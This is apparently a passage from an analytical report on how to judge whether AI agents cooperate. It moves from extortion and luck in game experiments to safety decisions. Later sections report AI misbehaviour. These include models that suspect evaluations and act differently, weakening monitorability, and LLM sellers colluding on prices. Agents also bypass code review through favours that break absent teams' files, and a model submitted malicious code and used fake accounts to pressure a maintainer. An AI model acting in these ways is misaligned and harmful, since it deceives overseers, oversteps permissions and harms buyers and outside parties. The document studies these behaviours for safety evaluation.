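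A ten-percentage-point cut in cooperation cost the students about €0.011 per round and the strong extortioner €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' resistance as costly punishment, and more than half the students said equality had influenced their decisions. But simple reciprocity probably explains part of the result. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected, and the extortioners opened with a defection while the generous programs opened with cooperation.

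Later experiments suggest that acceptance depends on the circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite ranking of the two strategies. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts just destroy cooperation.

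Unequal power also makes extortion more profitable. In one treatment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players earned 27.1 cents if they were extortionate and 22.1 cents if they weren't. Their partners earned 16.1 and 22.1 cents respectively. The two players' averages add up to 43.2 cents with extortion and 44.2 without, so the extortion would have been hard to detect from the total.

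Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner may not make them less greedy if an outside reward makes extortion worthwhile. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players competed for a €10 bonus. The extortionate ones outscored their partners but earned less from the game itself than generous players did in a version without the bonus. Their partners often defected, even though this reduced their own earnings, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative because the bonus more than made up for the earnings they lost.

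## Judging high joint welfare that rests on luck or aligned interests

A pair can also do well without either agent helping or exploiting the other. The agents may have had lucky payoffs, their choices may have happened to match, or they may be in a game where selfish play is best for both. A high joint payoff is then weak evidence of how either agent will do with another partner or in another game.

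### Lucky payoffs

When chance affects the payoffs, a player's realised payoff is what it receives, and its expected payoff is the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose that in each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair has a one-in-ten chance of a joint windfall of 10 points, whatever the players choose. Two permanent defectors together earn 2 points in an ordinary round and 12 in a lucky one, while two unconditional cooperators earn 6 or 16. The defectors outscore the cooperators when they get the windfall and the cooperators don't, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of single rounds.

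Over ten rounds, the cooperators earn 40 points more from the game itself, so the defectors need at least five more windfalls to come out ahead. The chance of that is about one in 1,600. Over *n* rounds, the expected gap between the pairs is 4*n* points, while the standard deviation of the difference in their windfall points is about 4.2√*n*. The two are almost equal after one round, but after ten the gap is about three times the standard deviation.

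More rounds help only if each round's luck is drawn separately. A pair that happens to be in a market that adds 10 points to every round's score will look good however long the evaluator watches. Luck also matters more when an evaluator picks the best of many pairs. If 20 pairs of permanent defectors are compared with one pair of cooperators, the chance that at least one pair of defectors outscores the cooperators is 79% after one round and about 1% after ten.

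An evaluator who can see the windfalls can correct for them by adding them to both the baseline and the highest possible sum. The lucky defectors then have a joint-welfare score of (12 − 12) ÷ (16 − 12) = 0, the same as unlucky defectors. Without this correction, their score is (12 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 2.5, although the score should never exceed 1.

### Lucky choices

Two friends in the Battle of the Sexes who each toss a coin to choose a concert meet half the time and earn 1.5 together on average, the same as two full altruists in their mixed equilibrium. Members of both pairs choose each concert half the time, so an evaluator can't tell the pairs apart by watching more rounds. The evaluator can separate them by telling one friend where the other is going. A full altruist will go to the same concert, while a coin-tosser will still choose the wrong one half the time. A selfish friend would also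 go to the same concert, so this test shows whether an agent cares about the result, but not whose payoff it cares about.

An evaluator would struggle even to distinguish coin-tossers from selfish friends, who meet in 4/9 of rounds in their symmetric equilibrium. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would require about 600 rounds. In a short record, an observer might also easily mistake luck for a convention, since two coin-tossers meet in at least eight rounds out of ten about 5% of the time.

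Random play scores surprisingly well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the baseline is also the worst possible total. Two players who choose by coin toss average a combined 4.5 points per round, which gives a joint-welfare score of 0.625.

### When selfish play is best for everyone

Two housemates each decide whether to get a flu vaccine. Net of the inconvenience, each vaccination is worth 2 points to the person who gets it and 1 point to the other, who is then less likely to catch flu at home. If both get vaccinated, each gets 3 points. Whatever the other does, getting vaccinated is the better choice for a selfish housemate and for one with any altruism weight (α) up to 1, so we can't infer motive from the choice.

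The housemates earn 6 points, the highest possible total. Both cooperated under the joint-optimum reading, but not under the giving-way reading, because neither gave anything up. Their joint-welfare score is undefined because selfish play already earns the maximum, so the formula divides 0 by 0. That seems right, since cooperation could not raise the total. The housemates would score a perfect 1 on a scale that runs from everyone refusing to everyone acting, like the one Tewolde and colleagues used for their social dilemmas.

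A lack of defection is equally uninformative when interests coincide. *What counts as defection?* proves that, under its formal definition, nobody can defect in a game where all players get the same payoff. An evaluator could learn more about the housemates by changing the payoffs. If side effects made the vaccine worth −0.5 to the person who gets it, a selfish housemate would refuse it, while one with an α above 1/3 would still accept.

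In biology, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, call a behaviour cooperative only if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. This excludes by-product benefits such as an elephant's dung, which is useful to the dung beetle but which it would be odd to call cooperation. Two species of bacteria that merely feed on each other's waste are also not cooperating. One of them would be cooperating if it evolved to produce more waste because the other then thrives and feeds it better in return.

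By this test, the vaccinated housemates aren't cooperating, because each would get the vaccine even if it didn't help the other. Two grim trigger players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are cooperating, because each gains from it only by benefiting a partner who would otherwise retaliate. West and colleagues count reciprocity among the explanations of cooperation. For a trained program, the nearest equivalent of their test is whether training reinforced the behaviour because it helped others.

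### Replacing the agent with a selfish one

Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, propose a remedy that covers both luck and aligned interests. They compare what an agent brings about with what a self-interested agent would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the other agents behave. The evaluator chooses how far ahead in time and how far away in space to look for consequences.

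The evaluator works out what the self-interested agent would do by holding the other agents' policies fixed. These policies then become part of the environment, and the game becomes a Markov decision process, a model in which a single decision-maker's actions affect its payoff and the next state. Standard methods can solve such problems. Barnett and colleagues apply the measure to many kinds of behaviour in social dilemmas and predator-prey games, and offer it to designers who want to check that a system really is cooperative.

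For the small games used here, a simple version of the comparison is

credit = expected result with the agent − expected result with a selfish agent in its place

The result can be measured as either the sum of the payoffs or the partner's payoff, and the table gives both per round. The first two rows include the expected windfall of 1 point. The selfish replacement looks only one round ahead.

| Agent and partner | Sum with the agent | Sum with a selfish replacement | Credit, by sum | Credit, by partner's payoff |
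|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defector with another | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperator with another | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| The same cooperators, temptation 7, no windfall | 6 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Coin-tosser with another, Battle of the Sexes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Friend who never concedes, with a trained learner | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccinated housemate with another | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The windfall cancels out because it is equally likely with the agent and with its replacement. The housemates get no credit. Neither does the friend who never concedes, although the cruder method of asking what would be lost if one player acted differently gave that friend credit for all 3 points. When the temptation payoff is 7, the two columns differ on the unconditional cooperator, who raises its partner's payoff by 3 points but lowers the pair's total by 1, so the evaluator still has to decide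 whose payoffs matter.

Measured by the partner's payoff, the coin-tosser gets a little credit because it goes to the partner's favourite half the time, whereas a selfish friend facing a coin-tosser would always go to their own. A full altruist who chooses between the two places with even odds gets the same credit, because the comparison measures the difference an agent makes, and agents with different motives can make the same difference. People seem to consider both motive and difference made when they judge whether someone helped. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, model these judgements as a combination of the person's inferred intention and what would have happened without the action.

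The benchmark is ambiguous when a selfish agent has several equally good choices. In the selfish friends' mixed equilibrium, each friend expects 2/3 from either concert, so the pair expects 4/3 in total. If a selfish replacement always goes to its own favourite, the pair earns 1 on average, but if it always goes to the other's favourite, they earn 2. A selfish friend's credit can therefore be anything from −2/3 to 1/3, depending on how the evaluator breaks the tie.

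### The selfish agent in a repeated game

Two selfish agents who play grim trigger at δ = 0.9 get no credit if the evaluator's horizon covers the whole game, because an equally patient selfish replacement for either one would also cooperate and leave the total payoff unchanged. If the evaluator looks only one round ahead, the replacement defects and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the agent it replaced gets a credit of 1.

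The evaluator also needs to hold the partner's policy fixed, not just its moves. The partner cooperated in every recorded round, so replaying those moves makes it look as if it would have cooperated whatever happened. The replacement therefore defects, and the agent gets credit for passing up a gain that was never available.

A credit of zero doesn't show that an agent is selfish, though it fits the view that the selfish pair is only complying with incentives. A full altruist paired with a grim trigger player would also cooperate throughout and get zero, because its altruism makes no difference there. It would earn credit in a game where a selfish agent would act differently. Suppose both players know that the game lasts ten rounds, and the partner follows grim trigger mechanically to the end. A selfish agent cooperates nine times and then defects, for a joint total of 59. The altruist cooperates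 in all ten rounds, which raises the total to 60 and gives it a credit of 1.

The selfish pair passes West and colleagues' test because each player's cooperation helps that player by benefiting the other. But the pair gets no credit in Barnett and colleagues' counterfactual comparison, because any patient selfish agent would have done the same.

Planning further ahead can also change how much an agent cooperates without changing its motive. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) studies simulated agents whose concern for their partner is set separately from their planning depth. Deeper planning could greatly increase cooperation when the agents expected strong reciprocity, and could slightly reduce it when they expected little. An agent that cooperates more after its planning is upgraded may only have become better at foreseeing retaliation.

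### How far interests already align

An evaluator can also measure the game itself, to see how much good behaviour it demands. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, imagine that each of *n* players keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

reward after the exchange = *s* × own reward + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

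The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which cooperation is dominant for everyone. In a two-player game, *s* corresponds to 1 − α. Cooperation becomes dominant in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma at α = 2/5, so the self-interest level is 0.6. Willis and colleagues use a milder version, in which defecting gains a player 1 point and cooperating gives the partner 3, and find a level of 0.75.

The level runs from 1/*n*, where players must value everyone's reward equally, to 1, where entirely selfish players cooperate. The vaccine game would score 1, though it isn't a social dilemma. The closer the level is to 1, the less we can infer about the players from a good result.

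More players usually make cooperation harder. If three people play the milder game and each cooperator's 3 points are split between the other two, the share of their rewards that players can keep falls to 0.6. But if each cooperator gives all 3 points to the next player in a circle, players can keep 0.75, as long as each shares the rest only with the player whose choice affects them.

Cooperation that depends on future rounds doesn't count as alignment here. Two selfish grim trigger players cooperate at a discount factor of δ = 0.9, but cooperation isn't dominant because either player would do better to defect against a permanent defector. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change its level of alignment either, because selfish players reason backwards from the last round.

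*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), by the same four researchers, extends the measure to games that unfold over many steps. These games are too complex to solve by hand, so the researchers trained programs to maximise their own rewards, then made them share more and more of those rewards until the group did about as well as it ever would. They started from selfish policies to make sure the incentives were strong enough to change selfish behaviour.

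In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and not at all once it is bare. The group collected 295 apples on average when agents kept a third of their rewards and shared the rest, and 540 when they kept 29%. The most they can keep before the harvest drops is therefore between 29% and 33%. At 29%, an agent values its own apple two and a half times as much as each other agent's. In Clean Up, where somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow, the limit is between 25% and 29%. In a recorded game of Clean Up after training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full time and picked no apples.

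A third game, Externality Mushrooms, is not a social dilemma, although it looks like one. Sharing rewards didn't improve the group's results. Red mushrooms give 1 point to whoever eats them, while green ones give 2 points shared among all five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones and benefiting when others eat the new ones. Agents trained with the usual method learned this only when the researchers added players gradually. Otherwise, they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms.

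An observer could easily think that agents eating green mushrooms are generous, when they are serving their own interests, and that agents eating red ones are selfish, when they are failing to serve their own interests. The counterfactual comparison can lead to a similar mistake. If the selfish replacement is a program that never learned the value of green mushrooms, the comparison will count an agent as cooperative even though it eats them for its own benefit.

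### Giving credit without seeing payoffs

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose the Intended Cooperation Value for cases where an evaluator knows the agents' policies but not their payoffs. An agent scores higher when its actions make its teammates more certain about what to do, or bring the agents' preferred actions closer together.

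In their example, two players in a maze share a reward if both reach a target. The first player steps on a key, which opens a lock next to the second. Suppose the second player can move in four directions and was at first equally likely to go left or down. Its certainty is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy, where entropy measures how spread out its choices are. Here that is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If it now goes left with probability 90% and down with probability 10%, its certainty rises to 1.53 bits, and the first player gets credit for the increase of 0.53 bits. The full measure averages such changes over the whole game and over the possible orders in which the players act.

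The first player gets credit for opening the path even if the second player has already chosen to go down, which protects the first player's score from bad luck in a teammate's choice. In a game where agents had to pick up apples together, teammates' expected rewards generally rose when certainty rose.

But certainty can also come from a threat. In a game of tag, Selmonaj and colleagues found that prey became more certain about what to do as predators approached, although their prospects got worse. In Chicken, a driver who visibly commits to crossing the one-lane bridge makes the other driver almost certain to yield, and would probably score well on the measure. The measure tracks influence, so an evaluator needs some evidence about payoffs before calling that influence cooperative.

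### Judging a partner by results alone

Agents face the same problem when they judge each other. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), Peysakhovich and Lerer designed an agent that judges its partner only by how much the agent itself earns. Before play, it learns a cooperative policy and a selfish one, and simulates games with both kinds of partner to estimate what it would earn with each. During play, it cooperates as long as its running total stays above a threshold near the low end of what it earned with cooperative partners. If the total drops below the threshold, it switches to the selfish policy until the total recovers.

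Judging a partner by results works well when an agent can't see its partner. In one game, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. A young fish is worth 1 point, or 3 if the agent lets it swim across and mature on the partner's side. Agents that judged by results kept cooperating with cooperative partners and quickly limited their losses to greedy ones.

A version of the video game Pong showed the weakness of judging a partner by results. Scoring earned a player 1 point and took 2 from the opponent, so the pair did best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. Against an agent that judged this way, a partner did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by defecting. When the researchers changed the penalty to a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which is the same expected loss, the partner did 5.7 points better by defecting. The agent lost nothing on nine goals out of ten, so it could take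 a long time to notice that its partner was trying to score. Against an older strategy by the same researchers, which estimates the expected consequences of each of the partner's moves, the partner still did 2.5 points better by cooperating.

Over a long enough game, results do show how the partner plays, provided that the effects of chance even out. The strategy based on expected consequences requires observing the partner's moves and estimating their effects accurately, which is demanding and sometimes impossible. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend combining both kinds of evidence.

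People also put a lot of weight on results. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, had one player divide $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, another a fair one and the third a generous one, but any die could produce any of the three. When the other player could then respond to the division, people relied heavily on how the die landed, even though the choice of die showed what the first player had intended.

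In a later experiment with two dice, *To Punish or to Leave* separated the decision to reward or punish a partner from the decision to play with that partner again. The paper predicted that people would consider both intention and result when punishing, but only intention when choosing a partner, because a person's intentions better predict what they will do next.

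## Choosing the verdict for a safety decision

People usually judge an agent because they have to decide something, such as whether to release it, how closely to watch it, what rules to set for it, or who should be held responsible for the damage it did. Which of the three definitions they should rely on depends on which mistake would be worst.

Suppose that approving a good agent brings a benefit B, approving a bad one does harm C, and refusing changes nothing. If *p* is the probability that the agent is bad, approval is worthwhile when

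*p* < B/(B + C)

If the harm from approving a bad agent would be as large as the benefit from approving a good one, the evaluator can approve any agent whose probability of being bad, *p*, is below 50%. If the harm would be 99 times as large, *p* has to be below 1%. Both what counts as a bad agent and what evidence can lower *p* depend on the decision.

### Releasing an agent among strangers

An agent among strangers may meet reciprocators, exploiters, beginners and copies of itself. The worst mistake is to release an agent that did well with its test partners but exploits other partners or lets them exploit it. The outcome definition is the best safeguard against this, as long as the evaluator tests the agent with many kinds of partner and records each player's payoff separately. Affonso, for example, paired language models with each other and with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, constant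 cooperation and constant defection.

A kind motive is not enough to settle a safety decision. In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, because hardly anyone would deploy an altruist that others can exploit. It wants agents that bring about mutually beneficial results even when exploiters are present.

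Exploitable agents can also make other agents behave worse. Suppose a selfish newcomer plays repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas at δ = 0.9 with partners it can't tell apart. Constant cooperation earns it 30 against either an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player. Constant defection earns it 50 against the unconditional cooperator and 14 against tit-for-tat. If a share *u* of the partners cooperate unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat, constant defection earns more on average when 50*u* + 14(1 − *u*) > 30, or *u* > 4/9. A developer who releases enough unconditional cooperators therefore gives other selfish agents a reason to defect.

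The reliability of the outcome verdict depends on which partners the agent is tested with, and the partners that matter most may not exist yet. Developers will also replace existing partners with newer models, which can cooperate at very different rates. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

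### Giving an agent more power or less supervision

More power and less supervision both make it harder for others to punish an agent. The worst mistake is to assume that a compliant agent cares about others, since a selfish agent that cooperated under threat of punishment will stop when the threat is gone. Of the three definitions, only the motivational one addresses what the agent will do then. A small altruism weight won't be enough to keep an agent cooperating without the threat.

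But evaluators can only infer a motive, usually by changing the agent's incentives and observing how it behaves, and an agent that suspects a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

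Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is selfish, and that an altruist always cooperates in the last round of a game, while a selfish agent does so only if it suspects a test. If a selfish agent suspects half of all tests, an agent that passes one has an 11% chance of being selfish. If it suspects 96% of them, the chance is still 19.4%, so the test was hardly worth running. More tests help only if the agent can't recognise them all by the same clue.

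A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company didn't estimate how much these choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of suspecting a test.

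Reading an agent's reasoning also isn't enough to judge whether it is safe. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied nine language models that set prices for competing sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its stated reasoning didn't match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning best matched that structure also kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

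So the overseer should ask about motive before reducing supervision, but the answer will often be too uncertain to act on. If the evidence can't bring *p* below the threshold, the overseer should keep the supervision, which at least preserves the incentives that made the agent behave well.

### Setting rules for many agents

People who set rules for a market or a network rarely know the motives of the agents in it, and can't stop developers from swapping in agents with other motives. Their rules have to work for selfish agents too, so they should judge by outcomes. The worst mistake is to count only the payoffs of the agents that take part.

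Price collusion is the standard example. Each seller would gain by undercutting the others, but together they earn more if nobody does, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs that learn by trial and error set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

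Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents in plain language to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they collude. The agents set prices well above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit again than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. An agent also set higher prices when the researchers replaced its notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, so the agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid retaliation. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

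Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four developers. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated each combination of models 20 times. The collusion index is the sellers' average profit above the competitive level, divided by what that figure would be if they acted as one monopolist. This is the joint-welfare score with only the sellers counted as players. The index was 0.79 in markets with four Claude sellers, 0.72 with four Gemini sellers, 0.24 with four DeepSeek sellers and −0.15 with four GPT sellers.

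We can also use Lee's demand model to calculate how much surplus buyers lose. Their surplus is what the goods are worth to them minus the price they pay.

| Per round | Competitive price (1.33) | Monopoly price (2.05) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the four sellers | 0.33 | 0.80 | +0.48 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 | −0.66 |
| Total | 1.35 | 1.16 | −0.18 |

Sellers who all charge the monopoly price have a joint-welfare score of 1, while total welfare including buyers' falls by 13%. They are also cooperating by the behavioural definition, because keeping the price high is a concession. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's to 0.08. A threat to return permanently to competitive prices would deter that cut at any discount factor δ above about 0.54.

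The models in these experiments had instructions to maximise their own profit, so they fail the motivational definition. If every seller were instead fully altruistic towards the other sellers, they would all want the monopoly price and would need no threats to maintain it. They would meet all three definitions of cooperation, but the buyers would be no better off. So even when all three definitions are met, that is no evidence of safety for anyone whose payoff the definitions leave out.

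Buyers can also be harmed when the sellers' score is low. The GPT markets scored −0.15 because their average price, 2.62, was so high that it drove customers away. A regulator who looked only for successful collusion would have missed these sellers, who charged even more than a monopolist would.

Other shortcuts also fail. Calvano and colleagues found collusion by forcing a price cut and watching for retaliation, but *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that trial-and-error learners can sustain high prices without punishment. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) argue in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that inspecting the models and their prompts isn't enough. Their agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they chose a price every round from the full price history. Agents that worked from summaries, and only occasionally updated their probability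 of choosing each price, moved towards competitive prices.

The rule-maker therefore has to measure what happens to buyers and change the incentives. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared two remedies in simulated markets where pairs of language models chose how much to sell. According to Lee's summary, external enforcement reduced collusion, but a ban written into the prompt did not. Variety among the agents may also help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that when agents differ in patience, the less patient one has more reason to undercut. But variety doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In Lee's experiment, markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, higher than either model scored alone.

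### Favours that bypass review

Agents can also harm outsiders by being helpful. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two copies of a language model in a shared code repository. Each agent had its own task and could edit only the files it owned. Any change to the other's files had to go through a reviewer, who approved only harmless changes. Other teams depended on some of the files but took no part. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable, so an agent that needed a change to the other's file could get it only if the other agent made the change. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. The agent doing the favour has permission to edit the file, but the change bypasses the review.

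The agents shared no reward, and nobody told them to help each other. Within a series of tasks, only one agent needed the other's files, so the helper couldn't expect a favour in return. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In FavorBench, the researchers' own benchmark, each series had two warm-up tasks with the reviewer present and ten without. The helper did at least one favour in 58.8% of the 400 series. In a second benchmark, built from real software projects, the figure was 95%. Helpers explicitly refused in less than 4% of tasks in either benchmark.

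In some FavorBench tasks, called traps, the obvious change would break something that an absent team relied on, but a safe alternative always existed. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours caused this kind of harm. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude and between 25% and 75% for the other models, depending on the model and the warm-up tasks.

In a successful favour, the helper spends effort on the requester's task, the requester finishes its work, and the helper nearly always finishes its own. Either a positive altruism weight or a default of being helpful would explain the help. When the researchers cut the helper's turns per task from 15 to 4, favours stopped. An explicit instruction to help brought them back in 87% of tasks, so four turns were usually enough to help. That looks more like a default that lapses when turns are scarce than like strong concern for the requester.

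The researchers tried several remedies with GPT-6-Luna. The last three rows of the table cover trap tasks only.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Trap-task favours that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 86% | 45% |
| Agents may ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% | 44% |
| Agents may edit only what their own task requires | 0% | – |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 33% |
| No change, trap tasks | 77.5% | 44% |
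| Penalty for harming absent teams | 70.5% | 24% |
| Feedback that traces the harm to particular edits | 87% | 21% |

Telling agents to ask only the reviewer stopped the direct requests, but helpers read the messages to the reviewer in the shared channel and volunteered. Limiting what helpers could edit worked completely, but it left the blocked tasks undone. With feedback, the agents did more favours and much less harm. By default they had no way of knowing whom they were hurting, so even an agent that cared about everybody could have broken an absent team's service. In many cases, the agents seem to have lacked information more than concern.

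### Assigning responsibility after an incident

After an incident, investigators can wrongly blame a party that made no difference, or clear a dangerous one because, by chance, no harm followed. If the aim is to prevent the next incident, the second mistake is usually worse. Investigators should first judge behaviour by what the agent had reason to believe at the time, then use counterfactuals to divide the blame for any harm.

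Outcomes are a poor starting point for a safety decision. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm, but AISI still treated it as serious. That seems right, because an attempt that fails through luck or someone else's vigilance may succeed next time.

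In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. So a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour.

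The agent that causes a harm may not be the one that profits most from it. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened at the highest price and settled highest. Its partners priced a few cents below it and took more of the customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts by lowering its own price. DeepSeek made the most money, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator would pick Gemini if it punished whoever raised the price, but DeepSeek if it punished whoever earned the most.

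Choudhury and colleagues counted a favour as harmful only if undoing the requested change alone repaired what had broken for the absent team. Investigators could use the same counterfactual test to identify the edit that did the damage, but it doesn't determine how much blame belongs to the agent that asked, the agent that helped, or the people who let work continue without a reviewer.

Whoever deployed the agent is also responsible. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, telling companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Holding deployers responsible is fair because they chose the agent's incentives and could have tested the agent.

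### The most useful verdict in each case

When selfish agents cooperate in a repeated game, the motivational verdict is the most useful one if the incentives might disappear. If the game will certainly continue and partners can retaliate, an evaluator can rely on the agents' behaviour and the incentives behind it. Incentives also have the advantage of outlasting the agent. Developers replace models every few months, and Affonso's figures show that cooperation can change sharply from one version to the next, whereas a penalty for cheating applies to the new model too. That is a good reason to build incentives wherever possible and to repeat the motive tests for every version. But some people aren't protected by any incentive, and in their case an evaluator still has to rely on the motivational verdict.

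When altruists fail to coordinate, outcome and competence matter more than motive. Two kind drivers who still crash 4% of the time at the one-lane bridge need a rule about who goes first, because good intentions don't settle that. Judging their motives still helps to choose the remedy, as does testing whether an agent is unwilling or unable to cooperate.

Judging by competence is risky because the skills that help an agent cooperate also help it exploit its partner. An agent that gets better at predicting its partner can meet it at the concert more often, or learn how to make it always give way. Tilli also warns that cooperation resulting from a lack of strategic skill can give false reassurance, so an unskilled agent that looks kind may turn out not to be once it improves. It is therefore safer to give the pair a convention first, since this improves the outcome without making either agent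 more capable. If that isn't enough, the evaluator should repeat the tests of motive after any upgrade.

To detect exploitation, an evaluator needs to look at both behaviour (who gives way) and distribution (what each player receives). The joint total is nearly useless here, since an extortioner and its complying partner can have a joint score of 0.91. Unequal payoffs alone don't prove exploitation, though. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek earned more than Gemini by following a price that Gemini had set, and a partner may also do badly through its own mistakes. An evaluator who finds an unequal division should check whether the richer agent's strategy produced it, for instance by holding that strategy fixed and seeing whether the partner still gives way.

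In cases of luck or aligned interests, the best verdict is the counterfactual one, which credits an agent only with the difference it makes. The main difficulty is choosing which replacement to compare the agent with. In Lee's experiment, markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers had a collusion index of 0.73. The index was 0.33 when Claude replaced Gemini, 0.24 when two more DeepSeek sellers did, and −0.11 when GPT did. The Gemini pair raised the index by between 0.40 and 0.84, depending on which of these pairs it is compared with. Barnett and colleagues use a self-interested replacement, which suits the question of whether an agent is cooperative at all. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent should compare it with whatever they would otherwise use.

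### Separate properties in place of one label

All these verdicts describe an agent with a single word or number. Tilli, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, proposes replacing the verdicts, and the toy games that produce them, with separate assessments of 27 properties in five clusters. The list came out of a workshop at a 2025 summer retreat. The last column of the table relates each cluster to the cases discussed above.

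| Cluster | Properties | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational drivers | alignment, altruism, preferences about relative position (such as spite), impartiality, discount factor | whether an agent will cooperate when nobody can punish it |
| Modelling itself and others | theory of mind, judging others' trustworthiness, self-awareness, assumptions about unknown agents | why kind agents miss each other |
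| Communication and commitments | transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception | whether talking beforehand will help |
| Norms | expecting reputation to matter, understanding norms, following them, punishing violators, founding institutions | whether an agent will respect a review process |
| Strategy | goal-directedness, consistency, rationality, finding equilibria, seeking mutual gains, judging coalitions, exploitability | whether an agent will exploit others or let them exploit it |

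Tilli doesn't claim that these properties are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. For example, coerciveness could help an agent deter exploitation or exploit others. Under the plan, researchers must find out how each property affects interactions between agents and measure how far a given agent has it. Whole games would still be useful for checking whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

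Measuring properties separately lets an evaluator test each one with many different tasks, some of which may be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Affonso's results also support this approach, because models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining. But, as Tilli acknowledges, the results may depend heavily on how researchers define each property. The properties also overlap, and nobody yet knows how to combine 27 scores into a decision.

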